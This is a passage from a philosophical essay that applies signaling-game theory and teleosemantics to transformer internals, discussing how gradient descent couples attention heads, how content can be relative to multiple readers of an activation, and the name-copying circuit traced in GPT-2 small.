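Gradient descent adjusts writers and readers to each other, but with information that a player in Skyrms's models never has. The update to a writer depends on its readers' weights, as in the network with two weights, so it reflects how those readers would respond to signals the writer did not send. A sender that learns by trial and error finds out only whether the signal it sent led to success.

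Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared these two kinds of learning in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforced communication, each agent treats its choice of message as an action and learns from the reward that follows. In differentiable communication, the sender's output during training is a real number that goes straight into the receiver's network, and the gradient passes back from receiver to sender. Foerster and colleagues note that these messages "function as any other network activation", so during training the two agents are formally one network with a narrow connection in the middle. After training, the sender can send only discrete signals, such as a single bit.

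In one of their tasks, a warden sends one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can see whether the bulb is on, switch it, and announce that everyone has visited the room, which earns 1 if true and −1 if false. With three prisoners, both kinds of agent learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. In one strategy the differentiable agents found, the bulb showed from the third day on whether one or two prisoners had already visited, which was all the next visitor needed to know. With four prisoners, differentiable agents that shared one set of weights did best, and reinforced agents with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

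The difference was larger in a game with handwritten digits. Each of two agents saw one digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. The differentiable agents reached optimal performance by developing a binary code for the ten digits, while the reinforced agents failed to learn the task.

A simpler game from the same paper helps explain this gap. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends a message. Agent 2 sees another random bit $s_2$ and chooses an act $a$. The reward is 1 if $s_1 + s_2 + a$ is even and −1 if it is odd. Until agent 2 has learned to use the messages, every message earns an average reward of zero, so the outcomes give agent 1 no reason to prefer one message to another.

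The gradient can still favor one. Let $k$ be 1 if $s_2 + a$ is even and −1 if it is odd. The reward is then $k$ when $s_1 = 0$ and $-k$ when $s_1 = 1$. Suppose agent 2 happens to start with a slight sensitivity to the message $m$, and predicts a reward of $0.1\,m\,k$. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction by moving $m$ in proportion to the error times the prediction's slope, which is $0.1k$. Starting from $m = 0$, that product is

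$$k \times 0.1k = 0.1 \quad \text{if } s_1 = 0, \qquad -k \times 0.1k = -0.1 \quad \text{if } s_1 = 1.$$

Since $k^2$ is always 1, the push on the message depends only on $s_1$. Agent 1 learns to send positive numbers for 0 and negative numbers for 1, although the average reward for every message is still zero. If agent 2's sensitivity had started at −0.1, agent 1 would have learned the opposite code.

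Gradient descent finds some codes that trial and error misses, but the result is still signaling. In Planer and Godfrey-Smith's family of processes, the sender's rule must partly explain the receiver's and vice versa, and gradient descent meets that condition.

Researchers who study communication between networks treat both methods as ways for agents to learn a language. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) sorts work on how agents learn to communicate into these two categories. In *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024), Rita, Michel and colleagues describe Lewis games in which the sender and the receiver have separate weights and each gets a reward signal. They note that the message normally separates the training of the two agents on purpose, although researchers can make it differentiable. If a gradient between two components rules out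 signaling, then it also rules out signaling between Foerster's differentiable agents, even though they exchange bits across a real channel after training.

The comparison has limits. Foerster and colleagues set the boundary between the agents in advance, gave each agent its own observations, and made the channel narrow. They also added noise to the channel during training, which pushed the messages into two separate groups. Without noise, the messages stayed near the middle of the range. A transformer doesn't round the activations passed between its components to a few values, so its signals can vary by degree, unlike signals A and B in Lewis's game.

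### The record of coupling during training

Saved copies of a network from different stages of training show when its components begin to match. Wang measured the coupling between attention heads in saved copies of two Pythia models. This table gives the share of head pairs in Pythia-160M that were more than two standard deviations above chance, followed by the share that were more than two below:

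| Training step | Through the keys | Through the queries | Through the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
| 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |

Before training, the heads were aligned no better than chance. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, most pairs were strongly coupled through the keys and queries. Pairs aligned well below chance, which Wang calls avoidant, mostly appeared later. This order, with coupling before avoidance, is clearer in the larger Pythia-2.8B. At step 1,000, 79% of its pairs were well above chance through the keys and 56% through the values, and none was well below chance through either. By the end of training, half were avoidant through the values.

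The early rise is consistent with writers and readers adjusting to each other, since nothing like it appears with random weights. It does not prove that particular pairs did so, because many heads could have aligned with the same few common directions, such as those that carry the token codes, which would raise many pairs' scores at once.

Avoidance has no counterpart in a game with one sender and one receiver, because the receiver has no other sender's signals to ignore. In a shared stream, a head may work better if it doesn't respond to most of what the other heads write. Wang leaves open why avoidance is most common through the values.

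### Training as a source of function

Adjustment matters to a signal's content partly because it makes error possible. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches in the wrong direction even though their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Information alone gives no reason to call those states mistaken. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what selection favored it for, so a state can be mistaken when it fails at that function.

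Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a selection process of this kind. Evolution keeps traits that improve fitness, and training keeps weights that reduce the loss, so the function of a set of weights is how it helps reduce the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

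Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion seems right even though training usually involves a single network, whereas natural selection needs rival variants, some of which leave more descendants. The gradient still provides a comparison between the current weights and slightly different ones. Shea and colleagues' functional content also requires only that a selection process holds the rules in place. Training does this as long as it continues, because a change that mismatched a useful writer and its reader would raise the loss, and later steps would tend to correct it.

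The loss explains why a writer and a reader match, but not why they use one particular direction, since every rotation of the network has the same loss. The direction depends on the random starting weights and the course of training. Similarly, in Lewis's game, success explains why the players have a signaling system, and the starting conditions explain which one they have.

Training might also give a function to the network as a whole but not to its parts. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a fictional bank that rejects a mortgage applicant because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank explains that the network learned from old credit cases, and that the same program could have been trained on other data to judge political views. The applicant then points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number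 means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, because only the whole network assesses credit.

The bank's reply doesn't follow from the training history. The gradient adjusts each neuron's weights according to how its output affects the result, so neurons can acquire different functions within the shared task. To identify a neuron's function, a researcher also has to know what later components do with its output. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, emphasize such consumers, the parts of a system that use a state, and recommend studying the mechanisms inside networks to find out which states have content and what it is. For the same reason, they argue that similar activations in different networks are not enough to establish what those networks represent. Successful stitching shows that one network can use another's code, but establishing what the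 code means requires evidence about how both networks use it.

### Swampman and copied weights

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact duplicate of a person, called Swampman. Swampman behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary or personal history. On classical teleosemantics, Swampman's states have no content, because no selection process favored them for anything.

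The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match GPT-2's weights. Every probe, ablation and measure of coupling would give the same results as on the real GPT-2, as would tests that use only the current rules, such as the check for discretion. But the accidental network would have no functional content, because no process had maintained its rules.

Landau and Keren present the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but can acquire it once Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. This view also allows artificial systems to have content, since functions can come from learning and design as well as biological evolution. Unlike Swampman, the accidental GPT-2 could not acquire content this way if nobody trained it further, because its weights would never change in response to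 success or failure.

Companies run many copies of one trained network, most of which were never trained themselves. Each copy has its weights because training produced them in the original, much as an animal has its genes because they served its ancestors, so on a historical view of function the copy can inherit the original's functions. The same is true of a rotated copy, although many of its individual weights may have values that no training run ever produced.

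Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more skeptical about what such histories can explain. Wu distinguishes statistical encoding, which captures regularities in data, from a richer kind of representation, in which later operations respond to what a state is about and the system's own organization determines what counts as an error. Wu argues that teleosemantics, like other major theories, presupposes a system that already represents things, so it can't explain how a system first comes to do so. In Fred Dretske's account, for example, a state acquires its function during a learning period. Wu objects that the system must already have the right causal organization to learn in this way.

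The objection has less force against signaling models. Skyrms's urn models start with random rules, and their signals mean nothing until the players begin to succeed. The players need a channel and a way to learn, but neither is a representation. Still, a signal in such a game may not be the richer kind of representation Wu has in mind. Training can supply the history that functional content requires, but this doesn't establish that an activation is a belief.

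### After the weights are frozen

When training ends, the weights usually stop changing. A network can still pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, but it does so by using the same weights to respond to different inputs. No writer or reader can then adjust its rule to suit the other's. A claim that a frozen network's rules are in equilibrium is therefore about its past training, or about what would happen if a researcher changed the network.

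This affects Huttegger's test and functional content most, because both use payoffs for rules that the trained components don't follow. A researcher can measure these payoffs by forcing different responses in the frozen network, or can retrain some of the weights to adapt to the change.

Removing a signal without retraining its receiver can give the wrong baseline for calculating the signal's content. In Shea and colleagues' example with three states, the receiver does act 1 on signal A and act 3 on signal B. If a researcher removes the information by sending A every time, the receiver always does act 1 and earns an average of (7 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 3.67. If the receiver could relearn, it would switch to act 3 and earn 4, which is the correct baseline. The content of A is "state 1" with a baseline of 4, but about 0.91 for state 1 and 0.09 for state 2 with a baseline of 3.67. An ordinary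 ablation has the same problem, because the components that read the signal keep the rules they learned for it. To find the baseline that the definition calls for, a researcher would have to retrain those components without the signal.

Retraining can also show whether a reader's rule can change while the signal stays much the same. Laubrock fine-tuned otherwise identical models with and without 2,000 correctly labeled examples of human and AI-written news texts. The examples improved the models' judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed their judgments of chat messages. Probe results at the text's token positions changed little, so training had mainly altered how the models used the information there. In other cases, Laubrock found that post-training had also changed the representation. To learn how a reader would adapt to a fixed signal, a researcher should therefore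 freeze the weights of the writer and of everything that feeds into it, and retrain only the reader.

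## One activation with many readers

An activation in the residual stream usually has more than one reader, because every later component can respond to it. If ten components respond to the same activation in ten different ways, the tests for indicative and imperative content can give ten different results, and Lewis's game does not determine which of them is the activation's meaning.

### How many components read an activation

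Wang's map of GPT-2 small gives a rough idea of how many heads read one head's output. The strict standard left 717 linked pairs of heads, so the average head has about five linked readers among the 66 heads that come after it, but the number varies widely. The first two layers mostly contain broadcasting heads, whose output many later heads read, while the middle and later layers mostly contain receiving heads. Linked heads are a median of five layers apart, compared with four for all possible pairs, and the share of pairs that are linked roughly doubles with distance.

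The number of readers also depends on the kind of content. Every layer reads the token codes, and later neurons read them more strongly than earlier ones. The heads in the second and third layers read GPT-2's position vectors, but almost none of the other heads do. So an activation can have few readers or many, and a researcher has to check each case.

Wang also looked for directions that many heads share. Wang scored each direction in the stream by summing its alignment with the matrices that all the heads use to read and write and with the matrices at the network's input and output. From the ten highest-scoring directions, Wang picked the two most related to position in the text and least related to which token was there, because copying depends on finding where a token occurred before. Wang then deleted these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final matrix.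 The table shows how much of the copying ability this removed, how much it raised the loss on ordinary text, and how deleting two random directions instead affected copying.

| Model | Copying ability lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Copying ability lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
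| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.2% |

The two directions are a tiny part of Pythia-6.9B's stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, but the third column shows that deleting them damaged more than copying. In the Pythia models, the loss rose so much that the predictions must have been about as bad as guessing evenly among all the tokens, so the failure to copy may just be part of a general collapse. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large are better evidence that copying depends on these directions in particular, though their other predictions got worse too. The two directions aren't unique, however, because in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, copying suffered slightly more when Wang instead deleted the two directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text.

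The side effects matter for deciding what content these directions carry. A researcher who studied only the copying heads might conclude that the directions signal where to copy from, but that description would leave out whatever the other readers do with them.

### Signaling games with more than two players

*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) extends Lewis's game to small networks. One version has four states and two senders, neither of whom can identify the state alone. One sender sees whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other sees whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Each sends one of two signals to a single receiver, who chooses among four acts. Signaling systems are the only strict equilibria of this game, and they can evolve but aren't certain to.

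Artiga uses this game to answer a worry about the brain, where a single neuron can have up to 100,000 incoming connections. The example is how the brain locates a sound. Certain cells in the brainstem receive input from both ears and respond to the delay between the two inputs, which neither ear could supply alone. The example fits the game well, but both have several senders and one receiver, so they don't show what a signal means when several receivers respond to it differently. Artiga says the paper leaves open what determines content.

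Another of Skyrms's games resembles the residual stream more closely. Three senders observe which of two states holds, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The receiver cannot tell the senders apart and can only count how many sent each signal. In simulations, the players almost always evolved a system in which the receiver follows the majority, and this cut the error rate to under 3%. A component that reads the stream similarly gets only a sum, without a record of which component wrote what.

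With several senders, it is also unclear whether each contribution has a meaning of its own. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* illustrates this with a receiver who learns about a professor's clothes from two words, one for the garment and one for the color. The usual model gives the receiver a separate urn for each pair of words. If "rouge" replaces "red", the receiver has no urn for "rouge dress" and learns nothing from "dress" either. Each pair used to carry two bits, and half the pairs now carry none, so the average loss is one bit. In the paper's alternative, the receiver has an urn for each word and adds up the two words' support for each act. The average loss is then only half a bit, because "dress" still rules out the suits.

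Adding up the support is not enough. "Red" and "dress" together support the red dress twice, but they also support the red suit and the blue dress once each, so a receiver who chose in proportion to support would be right only half the time. The paper therefore adds a function that exaggerates the differences, which makes the receiver equivalent to a very simple neural network. A neuron in a transformer works in much the same way. This gives some reason to think that a single direction can have a meaning for a reader apart from everything else in the stream, though the argument so far covers only one reader.

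Skyrms includes a game with one sender and two receivers, but the sender gives each receiver its own signal, so this isn't a broadcast. The sender sees one of four states, and the players succeed only if both receivers do the right thing for that state. In a signaling system, one can say that the sender informs the receivers or that it tells them what to do, and Skyrms regards the two descriptions as equivalent in a game this simple.

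In Zollman's game, the directive solution requires sending the two receivers different signals, so a sender that can only broadcast the same signal to both has to use the assertive solution.

Economists have studied public messages mainly as a problem of honesty. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), a sender knows which of two states holds and makes a claim that nobody can verify and that does not itself affect the sender's payoff. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be what the sender gains in states 1 and 2 if the first audience learns the truth instead of believing the opposite, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the same for the second audience. The sender can be credible to the first audience in private only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both at least zero. In public, only the sums $v_1 + w_1$ and $v_2 + w_2$ must be at least zero.

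Suppose $v_1 = 3$, $v_2 = -1$, $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 3$. The sender would lie to each audience in private, but $v_1 + w_1$ and $v_2 + w_2$ are both 2, so it can be honest with both in public. A firm might be in this position if it wants lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. If instead $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both −3, the second audience's presence prevents honest communication with the first.

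Components that share one loss have no such reason to lie, but training adds up the effects of different readers in much the same way. If an activation $h$ has readers with outputs $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dh} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{dL}{dr_k}\,\frac{\partial r_k}{\partial h},$$

where $dL/dr_k$ includes everything that reader $k$'s output goes on to affect. Suppose that raising $h$ lowers the loss at a rate of 0.3 through one reader and raises it at a rate of 0.1 through another. The total slope is −0.2, so training raises $h$ even though this makes the second reader's contribution worse. The writer's rule is a compromise among its readers.

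In biology, an eavesdropper is a receiver whose response does nothing to maintain the signal, such as a cat that locates a bird by its song. A network has no eavesdroppers among its own components, because every reader that affects the loss also affects how training adjusts the writer, so a researcher can't exclude any of these readers from the list of receivers. A probe does count as an eavesdropper, because training never adjusts the writer in response to it.

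### Four ways to assign content

If we add a second receiver to the three-state example from Shea and colleagues, the same signal can have different contents for the two receivers. Signal A occurs in states 1 and 2, and signal B in state 3. Both receivers respond to A with act 1 and to B with act 3. Receiver Q has the original payoffs, so act 1 earns 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Receiver R has the same payoffs with states 1 and 2 swapped. The baseline for each receiver is 4, so the content of A is "state 1" for Q and "state 2" for R.

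One response is to accept this result and treat content as relative to each reader. The tests can then be used almost as they stand. But no one can say what a direction means without naming a reader, and a broadcasting head may need a separate answer for each of many readers. It can also be hard to give each reader its own payoff. The calculation for Q works because Q's payoffs are separate from R's. If the two share a single payoff, equal to the sum of both, and R keeps its rule, then A leads to a payoff of 11 in both states. Q's baseline is now also 11, because R contributes an average of 7. The payoff doesn't exceed the baseline in either state, so A has no functional content for Q. To get a sensible result, a researcher would have to isolate the part of the loss that Q affects, and in a real network the readers' effects may not separate cleanly.

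Alternatively, the researcher could treat the readers as one large receiver and assign the activation a single content. Together, Q and R earn 11 in state 1 and 11 in state 2, and their baseline is 8. The joint content of A is therefore "state 1 or state 2", in equal parts. This method gives one answer per activation and fits the way training adds up the readers' effects. However, it obscures that Q benefits mainly in one state and R in the other, and the answer depends on which readers the researcher includes. Suppose that forty readers respond to a direction in a fixed way and one reader varies its response with the context. The group's response then varies too, so by Lewis's test, including that one reader could change the direction's classification from an order to a report.

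Cao's position on brains, as Artiga presents it, avoids conflicts between readers by assigning content at the level of the whole system. A transformer produces only one output at each position, so there is only one receiver and one response. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret activations. On this view, the input text could have content, but a direction in the middle of the network would be just a stage in how the receiver works, so it could be neither a belief-like state nor an order.

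The remaining option is to deny that an activation with many readers has determinate content. This is reasonable when the readers' responses have nothing in common. As a general rule, it is too strong, because it would also deny determinate content to an activation that every reader treats as a sign of the same state. It would leave few determinate signals in the brain, where most neurons affect many others. It would also make it hard to say that an activation is wrong about an input, since a state can be wrong only if it has determinate content.

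Making content relative to readers seems the best of these options, because it shows where readers disagree and still allows a shared answer where they agree. Only the part of the content that depends on use can differ between readers. The probabilities of the states given the activation are the same for every reader, because the writer follows the same rule whoever reads its output.

### Why many readers might make a state more like a belief

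Having many readers could be evidence that a state resembles a belief, though so far it has looked like a problem for the tests. If many components use a state for many purposes, it isn't tied to any single act, as one would expect of a belief.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny developed an idea of this kind in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), and Spurrett (2015) explains it in *The Natural History of Desire*. The simplest control system links one cue to one response, as when a cockroach runs from a puff of air. Evolution can improve the input side, so that the animal uses several cues to track the same thing, and the output side, so that it has several possible responses to what it has detected. Sterelny calls the second improvement response breadth. An animal with both improvements has a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks something in the world without having the function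 of controlling any particular behavior. *Decoupled Representation* (2005) connects this with Millikan's observation that human minds separate the indicative and imperative functions that simpler representations combine.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, accepts that decoupling matters but doubts that response breadth is the right measure of it. A vervet monkey that recognizes an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. This looks like one representation with three uses, but it could also be three more detailed representations, such as "eagle close by" and "eagle far away", each with one fixed response.

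Papineau proposes asking whether the response changes with the animal's motivation. An animal that sees a fruit tree may rest in its shade when it is hot and climb it when it is hungry. The more detailed description doesn't help, because the tree is the same and only the animal's needs have changed. Papineau gives a similar example from learning. A rat might learn to press a lever whenever a bell rings, hungry or not. Or it might learn to press the lever at the bell only when it is hungry, and to pull a chain at the same bell when it is thirsty. Its representation of the bell is decoupled, in Papineau's sense, only in the second case.

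This suggests an experiment on a language model in which a researcher could hold an activation fixed, change the task that the prompt sets, and see whether a reader's response changes. The activation has to be the same each time. Papineau points out that frogs use separate visual pathways to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, so a frog that responds in many ways may not have any representation with many uses. Similarly, a model that both refuses harmful requests and labels them correctly may be using a different direction for each task.

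A goal can also have many uses. If a chess-playing network had a state that directed it toward winning, many components might read that state, and their responses would vary with the position on the board. The breadth of responses alone would not distinguish this state from one that described the position. Papineau's criterion does better because it depends on whether the response varies with the motive in particular. But to apply it, a researcher has to know which states are the motives, and finding them is often the purpose of the study.

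Sterelny thought the case for decoupled representations didn't carry over to desires. According to Spurrett, the main reason was that the parts of an animal have the same evolutionary interests. They gain nothing by deceiving one another, so simple internal signals, such as thirst, can usually control behavior without any representation of a goal. The components of a network share a loss, which aligns their interests even more closely, so the same argument would suggest that networks have little need for separate goal states. Spurrett replies that internal signals can be unclear even without deception, and that an animal with belief-like states and many possible acts may benefit from tracking the value of the outcomes. This reply seems at least as strong for a transformer, where many components write to the same stream and their signals can interfere. A shared loss is therefore not a good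 reason to assume that every state with many readers is a belief.

### Broadcast commands

A simpler objection to the argument from many readers is that an order can have many readers too. When the captain of a warship orders "battle stations", the gunners go to their guns, the engineers to the engine room and the cook to the first-aid post. The captain gives the order when an enemy appears, but also for drills and after worrying reports from other ships. It is clearly an order, even though hundreds of people hear it and do dozens of different things.

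Lewis's test gives the right result if applied to each sailor separately. The captain weighs many kinds of information before giving the order, but each sailor has one assigned post. Anyone who knows that the captain has given the order, and who the sailor is, knows exactly what that sailor will do. The sailors act differently because they have different posts, not because any of them makes a choice.

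An observer who doesn't distinguish between the sailors can mistake an order for a report. Suppose the captain gave the order only when an enemy was in sight. The order would then carry perfect information about the state, but this observer couldn't predict the act from it, so it would be a report by Zollman's criterion. The same problem affects the broadcast version of Zollman's own game, where neither receiver has any discretion.

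A direction in a network might have forty readers that all raise the scores of words such as "sorry" and "cannot". It would look important on any map of connections, and deleting it would have a large effect, but it could still be an instruction to refuse. So having many readers is weak evidence that a state is belief-like. It is better evidence if a single reader responds differently to the same activation.

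### A direction that is a report to one reader and an order to another

An invented example shows how reader-relative content could work. A language model receives requests about weapons, fraud, recipes and poems in equal proportion. A writer makes a direction $d$ strong for weapons and fraud and leaves it weak for recipes and poems. Each prompt also sets one of four tasks: to answer the request, label it as safe or unsafe, translate it, or count its words. The four tasks are equally common for every kind of request.

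Two components read $d$. When it is strong, the blocker lowers the scores of words that begin a list of instructions, whatever the task. When it is weak, the blocker does nothing. The commentator takes the task into account:

| Task | Commentator's response when $d$ is strong | Commentator's response when $d$ is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Raises "sorry" | Raises "sure" |
| Label | Raises "unsafe" | Raises "safe" |
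| Translate | Nothing | Nothing |
| Count words | Nothing | Nothing |

For an observer who doesn't know the task, learning whether $d$ is strong has these effects:

| | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| What the blocker does | 1 bit | 0 | 100% |
| What the commentator does | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 25% |

If we compare the shares of uncertainty it removes, $d$ is imperative for the blocker, because it determines what the blocker does but only narrows down the request. It is indicative for the commentator, because it removes a larger share of the uncertainty about the request than about the response. So the same activation means "hold back instructions" for the blocker and "this request is about weapons or fraud" for the commentator.

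The result for the commentator is more secure than the result for the blocker. Lewis's test also makes $d$ indicative for the commentator, because the commentator varies its response with the task and the writer doesn't. For the blocker, Lewis's test makes $d$ neutral, because neither the writer nor the blocker has any discretion. The result from shares of uncertainty also depends on how finely we divide the states, as it did with the leopard and the hyena. If we counted only harmful and harmless requests, the shares would be equal.

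This is different from a pushmi-pullyu representation. The hen's food call describes and directs for the same chicks through one response, so removing some of the chicks couldn't separate the two roles. In the invented network, a researcher could remove the blocker and $d$ would still be a report to the commentator, or remove the commentator and leave only the fixed response. The commentator can also combine the signal with information about what it is supposed to do, an ability that Millikan says an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations doesn't need.

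Millikan might well call $d$ a pushmi-pullyu representation for the blocker alone, because its function there is to hold back instructions, which helps only if the request is harmful. That would not make $d$ a pushmi-pullyu representation for the commentator, because the claim is only about how the blocker uses $d$.

Ordinary steering would not reveal this division, because adding $d$ to the stream affects both readers. The model would give fewer instructions and apply the label "unsafe" more often, and a researcher could attribute both changes to the model believing that the request was harmful. Path patching could separate the two effects by changing $d$ only in one reader's input. The researcher could then repeat the change under each task and see which reader's response varied with the task.

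## The tests applied to a known circuit in GPT-2

The direction $d$ and its two readers are an invention, but researchers have traced real signals from head to head in GPT-2 small. The best-studied case is a simple task, completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how the model does this. (This is a different Wang from the one who mapped the coupling between components.)

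### How the model chooses the name

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores the final matrix gives possible next tokens before the network converts them into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

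Most of this work takes 26 attention heads. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, counting from zero. The main path has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a record of its position into the stream.
2. At the last word, "to", inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend mainly to the second "John" and copy the record into the stream at "to".
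3. The record changes the queries of mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which also work at "to". They attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

Several of these heads have substitutes. Two induction heads supply the same kind of record as the duplicate-token heads, but through a different mechanism. When Wang and colleagues removed all three mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Two other heads lower the logit of the correct name, including 10.7, the head that suppresses copied words.

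### What the inhibition heads write

The inhibition heads could mark the repeated name by its identity ("John") or by its place in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four heads with their output on altered sentences. This table gives the resulting logit difference, which is negative when the model prefers the wrong name:

| Information about which name it is | Original position | Reversed position |
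|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit the formula $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name. Reversing the position therefore has more than twice the effect of reversing the name.

The information about position comes from the earlier duplicate-token and induction heads. Reversing it in their output had at least 88% of the effect of reversing it in the inhibition heads. Changing only the name in the earlier heads' output had less than 8% of the effect.

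Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the record of position contains. They expect it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because adding text at the start of the sentence hardly changed the results. This uncertainty affects the tests because they all need a list of states, and "the name occurred ten tokens ago" is a different state from "the first of the two names is the repeated one".

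### Finding the channels in the weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the directions that carry these signals. Composition scores between whole heads were too noisy, since heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's write matrix into 64 components by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

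Component $k$ measures how strongly the direction $v_k$ is present in what the head reads, multiplies that by $s_k$, and writes the product along the direction $u_k$, so a single component can only write along one line, at varying strengths.

Component 2 of head 8.6 (8.6.2) matched the query input of mover head 9.9 at five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's other components. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. In long strings of random tokens, these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

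To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. If 9.9 gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to the first "John", the score is 0.7. Removing the best-matched component of a single inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, though removing the one in 7.3 had little effect. These drops are small partly because the other three heads still write their own signals. Keeping only the best-matched component in each inhibition head lowered the score from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04.

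In another experiment, the researchers replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along the line of component 8.10.1 and varied its strength. Low values turned 9.9's attention away from the name that came first, and high values away from the one that came second. This happened both in 100 sentences where the repeated name came first and in 100 where it came second. The replacement had overwritten what 8.10 took from the sentence, so the chosen strength determined which name 9.9 avoided.

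The channels also affect the model's predictions. Swapping the signals in them between closely matched sentences removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name, although the wrong name scored higher than the correct one in only 35% of cases.

The inhibition heads are useful for more than pairs of names. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one object missing, which the model had to supply. By setting the strengths of three inhibition components, they could direct head 9.9's attention to particular places in the first list. Choosing the setting for the right place raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

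### Tracing signals from the reader's side

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, started from the receiving head instead. They decomposed the matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines where a head attends. The head's attention score for a pair of positions then becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

A term is large only if the vector at the current position contains $u_k$ and the vector at the other position contains its partner $v_k$. When a head attended strongly to one token, 20 or fewer of its 64 terms usually accounted for the score, and often only two or three did. Among the heads that write in the directions head 9.9 uses, head 8.6 stood out. When Franco and Crovella counted all directions, the known connections did not stand out from many others.

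They then removed or strengthened single signals, using either global edits, which change the stream for every later component, or local edits, which change only what one head reads. Removing a signal usually made the model worse at choosing the name, and strengthening it made the model better. Global edits sometimes had larger effects than local ones, presumably because other heads read the same signal.

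Both methods assume that singular vectors pick out directions the network uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give reasons to expect this. They trained a small artificial model in which they could observe the features directly, and the attention head's singular vectors came to line up with the features it needed. They also proved that this alignment occurs under certain conditions. Their evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M is less direct. In both models, a few terms account for most of a head's attention, and in Pythia, randomly rotating the singular vectors removes this pattern.

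A single mover head may have more than one function. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found several overlapping functions in the same mover head, along separate singular directions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that head 9.9 gets different signals depending on the order of the names. When the repeated name comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last word, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. When the repeated name comes second, the signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

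### Larger and newer models

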